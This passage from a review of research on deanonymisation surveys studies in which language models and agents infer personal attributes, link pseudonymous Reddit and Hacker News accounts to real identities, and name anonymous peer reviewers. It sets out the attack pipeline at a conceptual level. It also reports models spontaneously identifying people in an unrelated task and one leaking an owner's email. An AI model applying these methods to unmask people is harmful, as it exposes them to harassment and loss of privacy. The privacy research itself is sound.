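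A passing remark can reveal where someone lives. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) give the example of a commuter who complains about waiting for a "hook turn", a driving manoeuvre associated with Melbourne. The researchers labelled 520 Reddit profiles by hand for eight attributes, including age, occupation, income and location. GPT-4, the best of the nine models they tested, matched 85.5% of the 1,066 labels the researchers were reasonably sure of. It matched 98% of the labels for sex, 86% for location and 63% for income. These figures measure agreement with careful human readers, because the researchers did not check the labels with the users.

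On the same comments, the smallest Llama 2 model scored 51% and the largest 66%. Masking software that removed every place, date, organisation and number it could detect lowered GPT-4's accuracy on location to about 55%. The masking protected users most when they had stated a fact outright, and much less when the clue was a regional phrase or a local habit.

Knowing an author's attributes narrows the pool of candidates but doesn't necessarily identify the author. For example, knowing the author's sex, their home city of 5 million people and their occupation, which one resident in 1,000 has, would still leave about 2,500 candidates.

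Du, Li and colleagues automated more of this work in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025). In their system, one agent plans, a second collects posts in batches of ten, a third extracts personal details, and a fourth resolves contradictions. The system found an average of 86 attributes per user in a set of very active Reddit accounts. To test whether such profiles could lead to a name, the team took the ten users who looked easiest to identify and entered their attributes into LinkedIn's search filters. The search returned fewer than five people for each user, and only one person for one of them.

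They also profiled verified Twitter accounts and asked GPT-4 to name the owners. It succeeded for 86% of the profiles that the four agents built with Llama 3, a model anyone can download, but for only 75% of those that a single agent built with the stronger GPT-5. Using several agents can therefore make up for a weaker model. The percentages don't apply to ordinary users, because the owners were public figures and GPT-4 could draw on information about them from its training.

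### Testing an attack without exposing anyone

Lermen and colleagues tested the whole process, from a person's posts to a match. Scoring an attack requires knowing who owns each account, but an account with a known owner isn't anonymous. The team dealt with this problem in two ways.

One way to build a test with known answers was to find people who had publicly linked their accounts and then hide the link. Many users of Hacker News, a technology forum, link to their LinkedIn page in their profile. A language model removed names, web addresses, account names and code repositories from these profiles, and replaced unique project names with general descriptions. It left in employers, universities, interests and the names of colleagues. The other way was to split one Reddit user's history into two parts and treat each as a separate account. This makes the right answer certain, and the test can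 include anyone with a long enough history, whether or not they have revealed their name.

Both methods probably make the task easier than a real case, for the same reasons as in the blog and Twitter studies.

### The four stages

In the main test, the attacker knows a person's LinkedIn page and wants to find that person's Hacker News account among about 89,000. In the first stage, extraction, a language model condenses each account's comments into a short biography and the LinkedIn page into a similar summary of jobs and education. Unlike with the older methods, nobody has to decide beforehand which facts will matter.

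The second stage is a search by embedding. An embedding is a long list of numbers that summarises the meaning of a text, so texts about similar things get similar lists. The attack compares two lists, *a* and *b*, by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the calculation. If the LinkedIn summary is (2, 1, 2), an account at (1, 2, 2) has a similarity of 8 ÷ 9, or 0.89, and one at (2, −2, 1) has 4 ÷ 9, or 0.44, so the first account ranks higher. The calculation takes little enough computation to run on every account in the pool, and the attack keeps the 100 most similar.

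The right account is often among those 100 but not ranked first, so the third stage is reasoning over the shortlist. An inexpensive model reads the 100 biographies and picks one or abstains. A stronger, more expensive model, GPT-5.2, then checks only that match in detail, which keeps the cost down.

The last stage is calibration. GPT-5.2 gives a number for its confidence in the match, and the attacker accepts only matches above some threshold. Lermen and colleagues report how much recall is left at a given precision, for the 987 people whose accounts they knew:

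| Method | Recall at 90% precision | At 98% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix-style matching | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embedding search alone | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| Search and brief reasoning | 55.0% | 44.8% | 36.0% |
| Search and longer reasoning | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

At 99% precision, the full method found about 445 of the 987 people and made four or five mistakes. Search alone found 43, and the Netflix-style method found one. Longer reasoning made no difference at 90% precision but helped a good deal at 99%, so it mainly helped to distinguish certain matches from likely ones. The team read these figures off the results for the same 987 people, so an attacker who had to fix the threshold in advance might do somewhat worse.

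The older approach would do better than 0.1% if experts used it. The Netflix attack was designed for ratings and dates, but here it was applied to a list of 332 attributes such as cities, companies and programming languages. Much of the improvement comes from the biographies, which can include details that no fixed list contains.

### Film discussions and split histories

A comparison closer to the original Netflix attack used 9,781 people who discussed films both in Reddit's main film community and in at least one of five smaller ones. A language model turned their comments into film titles, estimated ratings and dates. Recall at 90% precision depended heavily on how many films a person had mentioned in both places:

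| Films in common | People | Recall at 90% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% |
| 2 to 4 | 3,693 | 8.4% |
| 5 to 9 | 1,118 | 23.2% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% |

Overall recall was 5.2% when the model reasoned only briefly and 8.5% when it reasoned more, a 1.6-fold increase. By comparison, recall was 15 times higher with ten or more shared films than with one. The number of films may not account for that whole difference, because people with ten films in common had probably also written more about each.

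At 99% precision, the language model method had a recall of 2.8%, compared with zero for the Netflix-style method. Lermen and colleagues say that the two methods used the same data and differed only in how they matched people. But in their illustration, the model also compares remarks about an actor and a scene, which a table of titles, ratings and dates would leave out. Some of the model's advantage may therefore come from using more of the text.

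In the last of these tests, Lermen and colleagues split the histories of 5,000 Reddit users into an earlier and a later part, discarded a year of comments in between, and searched for each later part among 10,000 candidates. Embedding placed the right candidate among the closest 15 about 80% of the time. To rank the proposed matches by confidence, a smaller model compared them in pairs, and each match received a rating based on its wins and losses, as in chess. This ranking needs a large batch of targets, so it doesn't help someone trying to identify one person. The full method linked about a third of the users at 99% precision. Recall fell slowly as the pool grew, and some matches remained possible even when few targets had a match in the pool.

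### An agent with a search engine

Those tests gave the attacker a list of accounts. In another test, Lermen and colleagues gave an agent only a summary of a Hacker News profile, with the identifying details removed, and let it search the web for the person's name. The agent named 226 of 338 people correctly and 25 wrongly, which is 67% recall at 90% precision. Each profile cost $1 to $4 to process, so each correct name cost $1.50 to $6.

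The agent did less well on Reddit. Of 25 academics, it named 13 correctly and 5 wrongly. Of 36 people who had asked for career advice, it named 9 correctly and 1 wrongly. Many of the career posts discussed software work in general terms and mentioned no employer or project, so removing the direct identifiers left little to search for.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested such agents on 822 fictional interviews, which a language model wrote from public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. The five best of 15 model configurations each named between 47.0% and 48.3% of the people, so even they failed on more than half. Two of the five used models that anyone can download, and the slowest took about six times as long as the fastest for practically the same accuracy.

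Finding the evidence was harder for the agents than recognising it. When the right person appeared anywhere in the search results, the agents named them 91% of the time, but even the best configuration brought up the right person for only 53% of the interviews. Ability still mattered, because more capable agents searched better. When GPT-5.6 Terra reasoned at length, the right person appeared in its results 53% of the time instead of 42%, and its accuracy rose from 39% to 48%. Some models could also name people from memory.

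### Whether attackers have become more able or only cheaper

Lermen and colleagues think the main change is that an agent does in minutes what could take an investigator hours. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, emphasises that people can now use ordinary tools and a few plain requests to do work that used to need technical skill.

There is good evidence that language models save time and money, though most of it concerns profiling. Staab and colleagues needed about 112 hours to label their 520 profiles, or 13 minutes each, and estimate that GPT-4 was 240 times faster and 100 times cheaper. Du and colleagues estimate that their system takes about 30 seconds and costs about $0.59 per person, while a human takes roughly an hour. Lermen's team didn't have human investigators attempt the same 338 profiles, so the "hours" their agent saves are an estimate, and nobody knows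 whether a patient investigator would have named more or fewer people than the agent's 226.

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, come closest to separating the attacker's ability from the data. They took groups of 1,000 subscribers from the Netflix data and gave the attacker two to eight of a subscriber's ratings, with half of the ratings off by a star and the dates off by up to 21 days. The original method and two general-purpose models then had to find the right record:

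| Ratings known | Netflix method | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 79% | 53% |
| 4 | 92% | 95% | 97% |
| 6 | 97% | 97% | 93% |
| 8 | 99% | 99% | 97% |

Ko and colleagues emphasise a lower figure, 56%, for the Netflix method with two ratings, but that version allowed for date errors of only 14 days. The 60% here is the fairer comparison because it comes from a version that allowed for 21. With eight ratings, the choice of attacker hardly mattered. With two, GPT-5 did clearly better than the specialised method, while Claude 4.5 did no better and varied widely between runs. A more able attacker gains most when the data are barely sufficient, and when data are plentiful, the advantage of a language model is that its user doesn't have to design an algorithm.

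A model may identify someone without an attacker asking it to. Ko's team also gave models two small tables with one person in common and asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 pointed out the matching person in 70% to 80% of cases and GPT-5 in at most 25%. Each table had only ten records, so the test shows that accidental identification can happen but not how common it is.

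### Easy targets

Lermen and colleagues say the prepared Hacker News profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. They accept that their recall may therefore be too high, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to real cases. Even if it does, precision may be lower in those cases. If the agent were given 338 accounts whose owners were ten times harder to name, and made the same 25 mistakes, it would give about 23 correct names, and fewer than half of its answers would be right. The attacker could require more confidence before accepting a name, but would then identify fewer people.

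Other researchers also chose material that seemed promising for re-identification. Ko's team took 40 search histories from a set that the internet company AOL released in 2006, selecting ones with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests. For ten of them, an agent proposed a name that the team could support with public records. The agent also identified one person from 30 masked chatbot conversations.

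The best available check on this selection is Wen and Li's search of all 1,250 interviews in the Anthropic release, most of them with people who weren't scientists. It produced 43 matches (3.4%), which the researchers verified as far as they could without knowing the true names. They used a small model, so a stronger one might find more. Still, 3.4% is probably a better guide than 67% to the share of people an agent would identify in a whole collection of ordinary transcripts.

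### Anonymised court rulings

The result in *Anonymity at Risk?* (Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus, 2023) seems to contradict the cost argument most directly. The team tested language models on 7,673 rulings by the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, which are published without the parties' names. The court checked the plausible guesses because only it knew the answers. The models named one person. GPT-4, which the team tried on only 50 rulings, gave no names.

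The models had only the ruling and whatever information they had retained from training. In a second test, the team used seven rulings that they had already traced to people by hand. For each, they collected about 100 related newspaper articles and mixed them with 1,000 unrelated ones. A program found the five most relevant passages and gave them to GPT-4 with a summary of the ruling. GPT-4 named five of the seven people, but only one by full name. Without the articles, no model named any of them.

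So the models failed mostly because they lacked evidence, as the agents in Wen and Li's test did when the right person never appeared in their results. But the second test made the search much too easy, because the researchers had found many of the articles by searching for the person's name, which an attacker wouldn't know. No published study seems to have repeated the experiment with an agent that can search news archives itself. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) cites the Swiss study as finding a low current risk for well-anonymised rulings. That was a fair summary for models working from memory in 2023, but it is weak evidence about the risk from an agent in late 2026.

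The rulings show that cheaper analysis can't make up for missing evidence. If no newspaper or public record mentions a case, an agent may find nothing to match the ruling against.

### What people say and how they say it

Most of this evidence concerns content, whereas the blog study and the experiments on code layout and syntax concerned style. Stylometry researchers usually try to keep topic out of their tests, but Lermen's method depends on topic. It compares summaries of what people wrote, and these summaries omit most of the rhythm, punctuation and function words that a stylometric classifier would count.

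Style and content expose different people. Stylometry needs a reference corpus of the author's own writing, while an attack on content needs only public facts about the author, which even a LinkedIn page written in stock phrases can supply. Someone who has never published under their own name may therefore be safe from stylometry but still easy to find if they mention their employer, their degree and the year they moved city. Stylometry is the greater risk for someone who writes a lot under their own name but mentions nothing personal.

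Some clues are hard to classify as either style or content. In one of Ko's cases, an agent found that an interviewee had described a research philosophy in nearly the same words as a public profile. An attacker could use both kinds of evidence, but Lermen and colleagues leave combining them to future work, so their figures don't show how much style would add.

### Language models and human-written code

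Far less is known about how language models change authorship attribution for code. Most published results come from classifiers trained on labelled programs, including the code language models used by Dipongkor's team and by Yemets and Horváth. An attacker with a general-purpose model can skip the training and give the model examples instead.

Choi, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *I Can Find You in Seconds!*, tested this with eight models from 2024 or earlier. They first showed the models 200 pairs of contest programs and asked whether the same person had written both programs in each pair, which was true for half of the pairs. The best score was 0.78 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That equals 89% correct answers if the errors were split evenly between same-author and different-author pairs.

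For larger pools, the researchers ran a tournament, because a model couldn't read hundreds of authors' code at once. With only one known sample per author, the right author won 65% of the time among 500 C++ programmers on GitHub and 68.7% of the time among 686 Java programmers. This is a demanding test because the right author has to win every round. For example, if the model compared five authors at a time and chose correctly in 90% of the groups, the right author among 500 would win all four rounds about 66% of the time.

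These results are strong for a single sample, since a random guess would be right at most 0.2% of the time. But the files came from projects with one contributor each, and an author's known and anonymous files may often have come from the same project. In that case the model may have recognised the project instead of the programmer, as in the test by Bogomolov and colleagues on 40 Java projects. Choi's team also ran two older trained classifiers, which scored 85% and 90.5% on contest code by 204 authors. Those classifiers had several labelled programs per author, so the comparison doesn't show which approach is better.

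Newer work on language models and code is mostly about identifying which model wrote a piece of code, rather than which person. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) reports up to 95% accuracy in telling which language model generated a C program. *Style, Not Self* (2026) tests whether a model can recognise its own code or pick out the code of another named model.

There seems to be no published 2026 counterpart to Choi's study, and no test in which an agent receives an anonymous program and searches the web for its author. Such an agent could search public projects for the program's unusual error messages, libraries or half-finished features, which a formatter doesn't change. How often that would work is unknown. The 67% for Hacker News profiles can't be used as an estimate, because those profiles described people's careers and a program usually doesn't.

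## How an author's other published work changes the risk

In the older studies, the attacker gathered the samples for the reference corpus, while an AI agent can search the web for samples. A language model can also recognise an author from text it was trained on, which the user may never have seen.

| Reference corpus | Who can use it | Whether an author can withdraw from it |
|---|---|---|
| Samples the attacker collects | Someone who can gather the texts and, usually, train a classifier | No, once the attacker has copies |
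| The searchable web | Anyone with a search engine or an AI agent | Partly, by deleting pages before anyone finds or archives them |
| Text a model absorbed in training | Anyone who can give the model a text | No, for models that already exist |

Deleting an old blog may keep an agent from finding it. But as Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, deletion doesn't remove what a model has already learned from the blog. That is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine its output. At best, deletion keeps the blog out of the training data of later models.

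Blind peer review allows a comparison of all three, because researchers write papers and reviews anonymously but publish a great deal under their own names. Exposure can also do harm. Wang and Luo (2026), in *ECHO*, report that a fault in a reviewing platform revealed the people behind more than 10,000 submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Reports of attempted collusion, harassment, intimidation and bribery directed at reviewers followed.

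Many authors post a named version of their paper online while it is still under review. Anyone who searches for the title can then identify them without any analysis. Authors can avoid this part of the risk by waiting until the reviews are finished to post it.

### Collecting papers by known authors

In 2003 Hill and Provost tried to identify papers' authors from citations alone. *Case for the double-blind peer review* (2018) gives their success rate as 40% to 45% and concludes that blinding works most of the time even in the worst case. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (2017) gives a similar range but adds that accuracy reached 80% for authors with 100 or more earlier publications. Blind review is supposed to stop reviewers from favouring well-known researchers, so an average of 40% is not reassuring if the method mostly identifies those researchers.

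*What You Submit Is Who You Are* (Payer, Huang and colleagues, 2015) used writing style and topic as well as citations. The team trained their system, deAnon, on 3,894 computer science papers and had it rank 1,405 authors who each had at least three papers in the collection. Its first guess was one of a paper's authors in 39.7% of cases, and its first ten guesses included at least one author in 65.6%. Putting all the features into a single list lowered accuracy, so the team trained separate classifiers and combined their scores. Citations of little-known papers were more useful for identifying authors than citations of famous ones, much as obscure films were in the Netflix attack.

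deAnon can still help an attacker identify a new doctoral student who has no earlier papers, because a large share of papers have at least one experienced author, such as the student's supervisor. The other authors are probably in the supervisor's research group, so an attacker who identifies the supervisor can narrow the search to that group.

Human reviewers did worse in 2016, when Le Goues, Brun and colleagues asked reviewers at three software conferences whether they could guess who had written the papers (*Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review*, 2017). Between 74% and 90% of the reviews contained no correct guess. Reviewers who called themselves experts on a paper's topic guessed more often but were no more likely to be right.

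Machines did much better with far more text per author. Bauersfeld, Romero and colleagues (2022), in *Cracking Double-Blind Review*, trained a neural network on the text of papers and the surnames in their reference lists. Among 2,070 authors with an average of 99 papers each, it correctly identified one of a paper's authors 73.4% of the time. With only the reference list and the first 512 words, its accuracy was 60.5%.

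The team also limited the number of papers per author, using a fifth of them for testing. For 226 authors, the results were:

| Papers per author | Over 200 | 200 | 100 | 50 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.6% | 76.6% | 75.1% | 71.4% | 62.5% |

Halving the number of papers per author from 200 to 100 lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, while halving it from 50 to 25 lowered it by almost 9. An extra paper therefore raises the risk much more for someone who has published little than for someone with a long record. More solutions per author had a similar effect in programming contests. For papers, the number of candidates mattered less. With 25 papers each, going from 226 authors to 5,292 lowered accuracy by only 6 points.

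All these authors were unusually prolific, though, because even the largest pool included only people with about 50 papers or more. The team also divided each author's papers at random, so the network could be trained on one paper and tested on its sequel. Few reviewers would have gone to such trouble, since training on the full text of papers by 2,070 authors took more than eleven days on one graphics processor.

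### A conference's own files as the reference corpus

Many conferences now require people who submit papers to review other submissions. Some also publish the anonymous papers, reviews and authors' rebuttals while reviewing is still under way. An attacker can then compare a review with every paper in the same conference and look for the one its reviewer wrote. Reviewers can't remove their writing from this reference corpus without withdrawing their papers.

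Wang and Luo tested this attack on F1000, a publishing platform where reviewers sign their reviews, so the right answers are known. They removed the names and other direct identifiers from 298 reviews by 256 people. The candidate pool for each review held a median of 414 papers from the same broad research area and period.

Their method, ECHO, first compares the review with each candidate's title, abstract and rebuttal, using 46 measures of similarity. It standardises each measure by subtracting the average over all the candidates and dividing by the standard deviation, so a high value means that a candidate resembles the review more than its rivals do. A weighted sum of these values gives each candidate *i* a score *Uᵢ*. To choose the weights, ECHO turns the scores into probabilities:

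*Pᵢ* = exp(*Uᵢ*) ÷ Σ exp(*Uⱼ*)

The sum runs over all candidates. If three candidates score 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. ECHO fits the model by looking for weights that give the reviewers' real papers high probabilities, then ranks the candidates in new cases by score. In a second stage, a language model reads the review alongside each of the top 20 candidates and rates how likely it is that the same person wrote both.

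With GPT-6 Luna, ECHO ranked the reviewer's own paper first for 34.6% of the reviews, compared with 0.5% for random guessing, at about one cent per review. The stronger GPT-6 Astra raised the figure to 56.4% at about 48 cents per review. Neither could exceed 67.4%, because the right paper wasn't in the top 20 for the other reviews. When Astra read every candidate for 20 of the reviews, it ranked the right paper among its first ten choices for 19 of them, at more than $11 per review.

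The version with Luna was right 28.9% of the time using only content and 24.8% using only writing style, though one of the two style measures may also have reflected topic. A successful match leads to a paper whose authors' names may still be hidden. Once the conference publishes the paper with names, the reviewer is identifiable as one of the few people listed on it.

The percentages may not hold for a large conference with thousands of submissions on closely related topics. F1000 covers many disciplines, and Wang and Luo divided them into only eight areas, so some candidates were probably easy to rule out. The reviewer alone also wrote each matching rebuttal on F1000, whereas a conference rebuttal usually comes from the whole team.

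### An abstract and five names

A language model can identify an author without collected samples if it already associates names with fields of research. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave models a paper's title and abstract and five names, one of which was the paper's last author. They used papers from 2024 and 2025 and removed those with earlier preprints, so that the papers were unlikely to be in the models' training data. The models had no web access and were given only the candidates' names.

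Qwen2.5-72B picked the right author from five candidates 42% of the time when the other four worked on similar topics, and 69% of the time when they came from a random mix of fields, evidently because it could rule out people who worked on something else. A second model scored 40% with candidates in the same field, and 37% when the other candidates came from a different database and were closer matches.

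Gloire and Mitra emphasise that 20 graduate researchers scored only 11% on the same task. But a random choice among five names is right 20% of the time, so the researchers did worse than chance. The task may have misled them, for instance if they favoured names they recognised. The model scored nearly four times as high as the researchers, but the fair comparison is with chance, and it scored about twice as high as that.

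Gloire and Mitra also report that an author's prominence made little difference. They looked at the smallest group of candidates that together received at least half of the model's confidence, usually about two people. This group included the true author 54% of the time when the true author was the paper's most published author, and 52% when they were the least published. Two names picked at random would include the true author 40% of the time, so the model did only modestly better than chance in both cases. The result also applies only to choosing from a short list of names. A faint association between a name and a field may be enough to choose among five people, but without a list, a model must have learned enough about an author to produce the name.

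### Naming reviewers from memory

Desai and colleagues tested that harder task by giving each model a single text and asking who had written it, without web access, a list of candidates or samples of anyone's writing. Their largest collection was 15,136 reviews that 3,342 people wrote for ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor their authorship had been public. One team member, who had been the conference's programme co-chair, ran this part of the study alone with an ethics board's approval, so the others never saw the reviews.

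| Model | Reviewers named correctly |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 38% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5% |

These figures allow for small differences, such as an abbreviated first name. If only exact matches count, Fable 5.2 scores 50%.

ICML also publishes a list of its reviewers. The team gave Fable 5.2 the 3,672 names on the 2020 list and told it to choose from them. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, accuracy rose from 55% to 76%. Reviewers could opt out of the list, so the highest possible score was 84%, and Fable 5.2 named about nine out of ten of the reviewers it could have found. With the list, the model only had to recognise the right name instead of recalling it. Wen and Li's agents were also much better at recognising the right person than at finding them.

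A conference could stop publishing its reviewer list, but the 2020 reviewers can't remove their names from existing copies of that year's list. They also wrote their reviews before any model could attribute them. They have probably published more papers since then, which would have made their old reviews easier to attribute even though the reviews never left the conference's files.

The 55% doesn't apply to researchers in general. Machine-learning researchers put most of their work online, and companies that train models have good reason to include it in their training data. On 1,559 recent public reviews from many other disciplines, Fable 5.2 was right 21% of the time, or 39% excluding reviews that a detector labelled as AI-written. With the same exclusion, it was right 78% of the time on reviews for journals in the Nature family, whose reviewers are often prominent.

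Each of Fable 5.2's answers also came with a stated confidence, which was a fairly good guide to whether the answer was correct. On the public texts, which also included papers, short stories and Reddit comments, a quarter of the answers had a stated confidence of 25% or more, and 87% of those were correct. An attacker who ignored the rest would still keep about 80% of the correct names. In the blog study, by contrast, raising precision to a similar level had halved recall. Only 0.3% of Fable 5.2's answers named the wrong person with a confidence of 80% or more.

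### How the team ruled out memorised answers

A model might name an author because its training data contained the same text with the name attached. That can't explain the ICML result, because the reviews had never been public. Six researchers contributed another 398 reviews from their own files, and almost all of these had never been public either. Fable 5.2 named the right person for 56% of the 398.

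For public writing, the team used only texts that appeared after 22 September 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 can't have been trained on any of them, yet it named an author of 43% of the papers that the detector didn't label as AI-written, and the account behind 17% of the Reddit comments. This control is slightly weaker for Fable 5.2, which came out about ten days after the team finished collecting texts. Its stated knowledge cutoff is June 2026, but later stages of its training may have used newer text.

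In an early run through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a model quoted the account owner's email address while attributing a text the owner had written. To prevent such leaks, the team sent nearly all its queries through a programming interface that doesn't pass on account details.

These controls don't stop a model from having read other work by the same person, and the study depends on the model having read it. The public list of ICML reviewers may also have been in the training data, but Fable 5.2 can't have been making full use of it from memory, because supplying the list helped so much.

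### Exposure and familiarity

If models recognise people from their other writing, those who have written more should be easier to name. Desai and colleagues tested this on 1,258 long Reddit comments by 870 users, counting how often each person had posted in the same forum over the previous year:

| Posts and comments in the forum | Comments tested | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 2% | 0% |
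| 1 to 50 | 569 | 13% | 7% |
| 51 to 200 | 254 | 33% | 18% |
| 201 to 500 | 223 | 54% | 29% |
| Over 500 | 165 | 69% | 36% |

A model that always guessed a forum's best-known regular would also do better on active users, but with so many users in the sample it would seldom be right. Accuracy also varied by forum. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 79% of the comments in r/cpp, a C++ programming forum, but only 13% in r/AskAnthropology. Desai and colleagues suggest that AI companies may train their models on more text from programming forums to improve the models' coding.

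In these tests a correct answer was a username, which is usually a pseudonym, so linking a comment to an account doesn't by itself reveal the person behind it. The link could still expose someone who opened a second account to ask an embarrassing question, particularly if their main account contains personal details.

Nobody outside the AI companies can check how much of a person's writing was in a model's training data. The team therefore gave each model only a name or username, asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3, and averaged two such ratings. Fable 5.2 never named an ICML reviewer whom it had rated 0, but it named the author of 76% of reviews by people it had rated 3.

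This rating, the model's familiarity with a writer, predicted success better than the outside measures did. In a random pair of Reddit accounts, one that Opus 5.5 identified and one that it didn't, the identified account has the higher familiarity rating about 89% of the time and the higher posting count about 78% of the time. For ICML reviewers, how often Fable 5.2 named them correlated only weakly with their number of papers (0.13) and number of citations (0.11). A researcher therefore can't judge the risk well from a publication list. A model's familiarity rating would be a better guide, and it seems to hold across models, since one model's ratings also predicted another's success.

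A low familiarity rating is less reassuring for someone in a small field. Opus 5.5 named the reviewer in six of 16 reviews for Nature journals even though it had rated those people below 1.5. The clues in a review may have narrowed the candidates to a few specialists. The rating is also only indirect evidence of how much of a person's writing the model has read, because a high rating might instead reflect how often other people mention them.

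Models can often spend more or less computation on reasoning before they answer. The team varied this for 442 comments from 216 Reddit accounts. These are the results for Fable 5.2:

| Familiarity with the account | Low effort | High effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| A little familiar | 8% | 18% | 38% |
| Moderately familiar | 70% | 71% | 85% |
| Very familiar | 88% | 90% | 89% |

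Desai and colleagues compare this with research on factual questions, where reasoning helps models most with rare facts. A model trained on a lot of a writer's work can usually name the writer at once, while a model trained on none of it has almost nothing to recall. A model trained on some of it may have learned a few facts about the writer that it doesn't recall directly from the text. Working out the writer's profession, country and favourite arguments gives the model more chances to connect the text with a name.

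The "a little familiar" group contained only 19 accounts, so the rise to 38% is an uncertain estimate. Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon also gained most in that group, which makes the pattern more credible. Cheaper computation may therefore make people with a modest online record identifiable even if they publish nothing more.

The same knowledge allows impersonation. Opus 5.5 wrote two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit users, given only the username and the forum, then tried to attribute the comments. It attributed at least one of the two imitations to the target for 45% of the users it knew well and had identified from real comments. A model's confident attribution could therefore name someone whose style another person had copied.

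Authors can't remove themselves from an existing model, so they depend on its developer to make it refuse to identify them. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 14 of the 1,258 Reddit comments through the programming interface, and for 323 through Claude Code. Refusals evidently depend heavily on how someone reaches the model, and an attacker will choose the route with the fewest refusals.

### Self-citations and topic

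Conferences usually tell authors to disguise references to their own earlier work. Bauersfeld and colleagues found that when an attacker has only the reference list, removing self-citations lowers the accuracy of identifying the author from 54% to 43% among 2,070 authors. But accuracy was still 70% using the full text without any reference list, so disguising self-citations does little to protect a complete paper.

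Reviewers sometimes recommend their own papers. Of the 1,559 public reviews, 106 cited the reviewer's own work, and Fable 5.2 correctly identified the reviewer in 80% of these, compared with 17% of the rest. Some of the gap may exist because people who cite themselves have published more and are easier for the model to identify even without the citation. Self-citations were too rare to explain the overall result, since about three quarters of the correct identifications came from reviews without any.

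The remaining clues are a mixture of subject matter and style. In one signed review for *Nature Sustainability*, the reviewer mentioned being mainly a wellbeing researcher and took a specialist's position on whether economic growth makes people happier. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer correctly and cited both clues, along with British spelling and slightly non-native syntax. According to its explanation, the argument about growth narrowed the field to a few specialists, and the language eliminated most of them. A model's explanation may not show how it reached its answer, but a knowledgeable human could use the same clues.

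To find out how much a paper's topic reveals about who wrote it, Desai and colleagues tested Opus 5.5 on 34 recent papers on language processing. In two versions of the test, they asked it to name two researchers who worked on the paper's problem and told it that they weren't asking who had written the paper. It named one of the paper's authors for 12% of the papers when given five keywords, and for 53% when given the title and abstract. When they gave it the full text and asked who had written the paper, again allowing two names, it was right for 76%.

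With so few papers, each percentage could be off by about 10 to 15 points. Still, an abstract alone seems to be enough to identify an author of about half of such papers, and an author can't leave the topic out of an abstract. The rise from 53% to 76% doesn't measure the effect of style, because the full text also adds methods, examples and citations, and the question changed.

Opus 5.5 correctly named a paper's reviewer 28% of the time when it read the review, but only 2% of the time when it saw just the paper's title and abstract. Reviewers therefore reveal who they are mostly through what they write, including remarks about their own background and work that they could often leave out.

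## Large candidate pools and missing authors

An attacker with an anonymous essay can't be sure that its author is among the candidates, as a researcher running a closed-world test can. The author may have published nothing else, or nothing the attacker has collected. The candidate pool is also usually larger than in a test, so more strangers will happen to write like the author. A method that scores 90% in a closed-world test can therefore be wrong nearly every time it names someone in a real case.

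### Precision when the author may be missing

Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the loss of precision. It combines the match probability, π, with three rates:

- T is how often the attacker gives the correct name when the author is in the pool (the recall).
- M is how often the attacker gives a wrong name when the author is in the pool.
- F is how often the attacker names anyone at all when the author is missing.

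precision = πT ÷ (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

The numerator is the share of all cases that end in a correct name, and the denominator is the share that end in any name. A closed-world test can measure T and M but not F, because the true author is always among the candidates.

Suppose that T is 50%, M is 5% and F is 1%. Here is what an attacker would get from a million anonymous texts:

| Match probability | Correct names | Wrong names, author in pool | Wrong names, author missing | Precision |
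|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | 50,000 | 0 | 91% |
| 0.1 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 9,000 | 78% |
| 0.01 | 5,000 | 500 | 9,900 | 32% |
| 0.0001 | 50 | 5 | 9,999 | 0.5% |

In every row, the method finds half of the authors who are among the candidates and wrongly names someone in 1% of the cases where the author is missing (F). In the last row, the author is missing in almost all cases, so even this 1% produces many false matches relative to correct ones. Even at a match probability of 0.01, the attacker would have to cut F from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 18,000 to reach a precision of 90%.

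An attacker has to estimate the match probability from the circumstances. If an anonymous complaint describes a closed meeting, the employer can be nearly certain the author attended it. If the same employer wonders whether an anonymous contributor to a public project is on its staff, the match probability might be 1%, and about two out of three employees the method named would be innocent. A language model's stated confidence doesn't solve this problem. Desai and colleagues found such ratings fairly reliable, but the same rating will be right less often if more of the texts come from people the model has never read.

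### What happens as the pool grows

To measure the effect of pool size, Lermen and colleagues repeated their search for the Hacker News accounts of people with known LinkedIn pages, using smaller samples of the 89,000 accounts. The right account was always in the pool. These are the recall figures at 90% precision:

| Candidates | Embedding search alone | Search and longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|
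| 10 | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| 100 | 74.0% | 82.0% |
| 1,000 | 47.6% | 68.3% |
| 10,000 | 40.3% | 63.2% |
| 30,000 | 35.1% | 59.0% |
| 89,000 | 26.6% | 55.2% |

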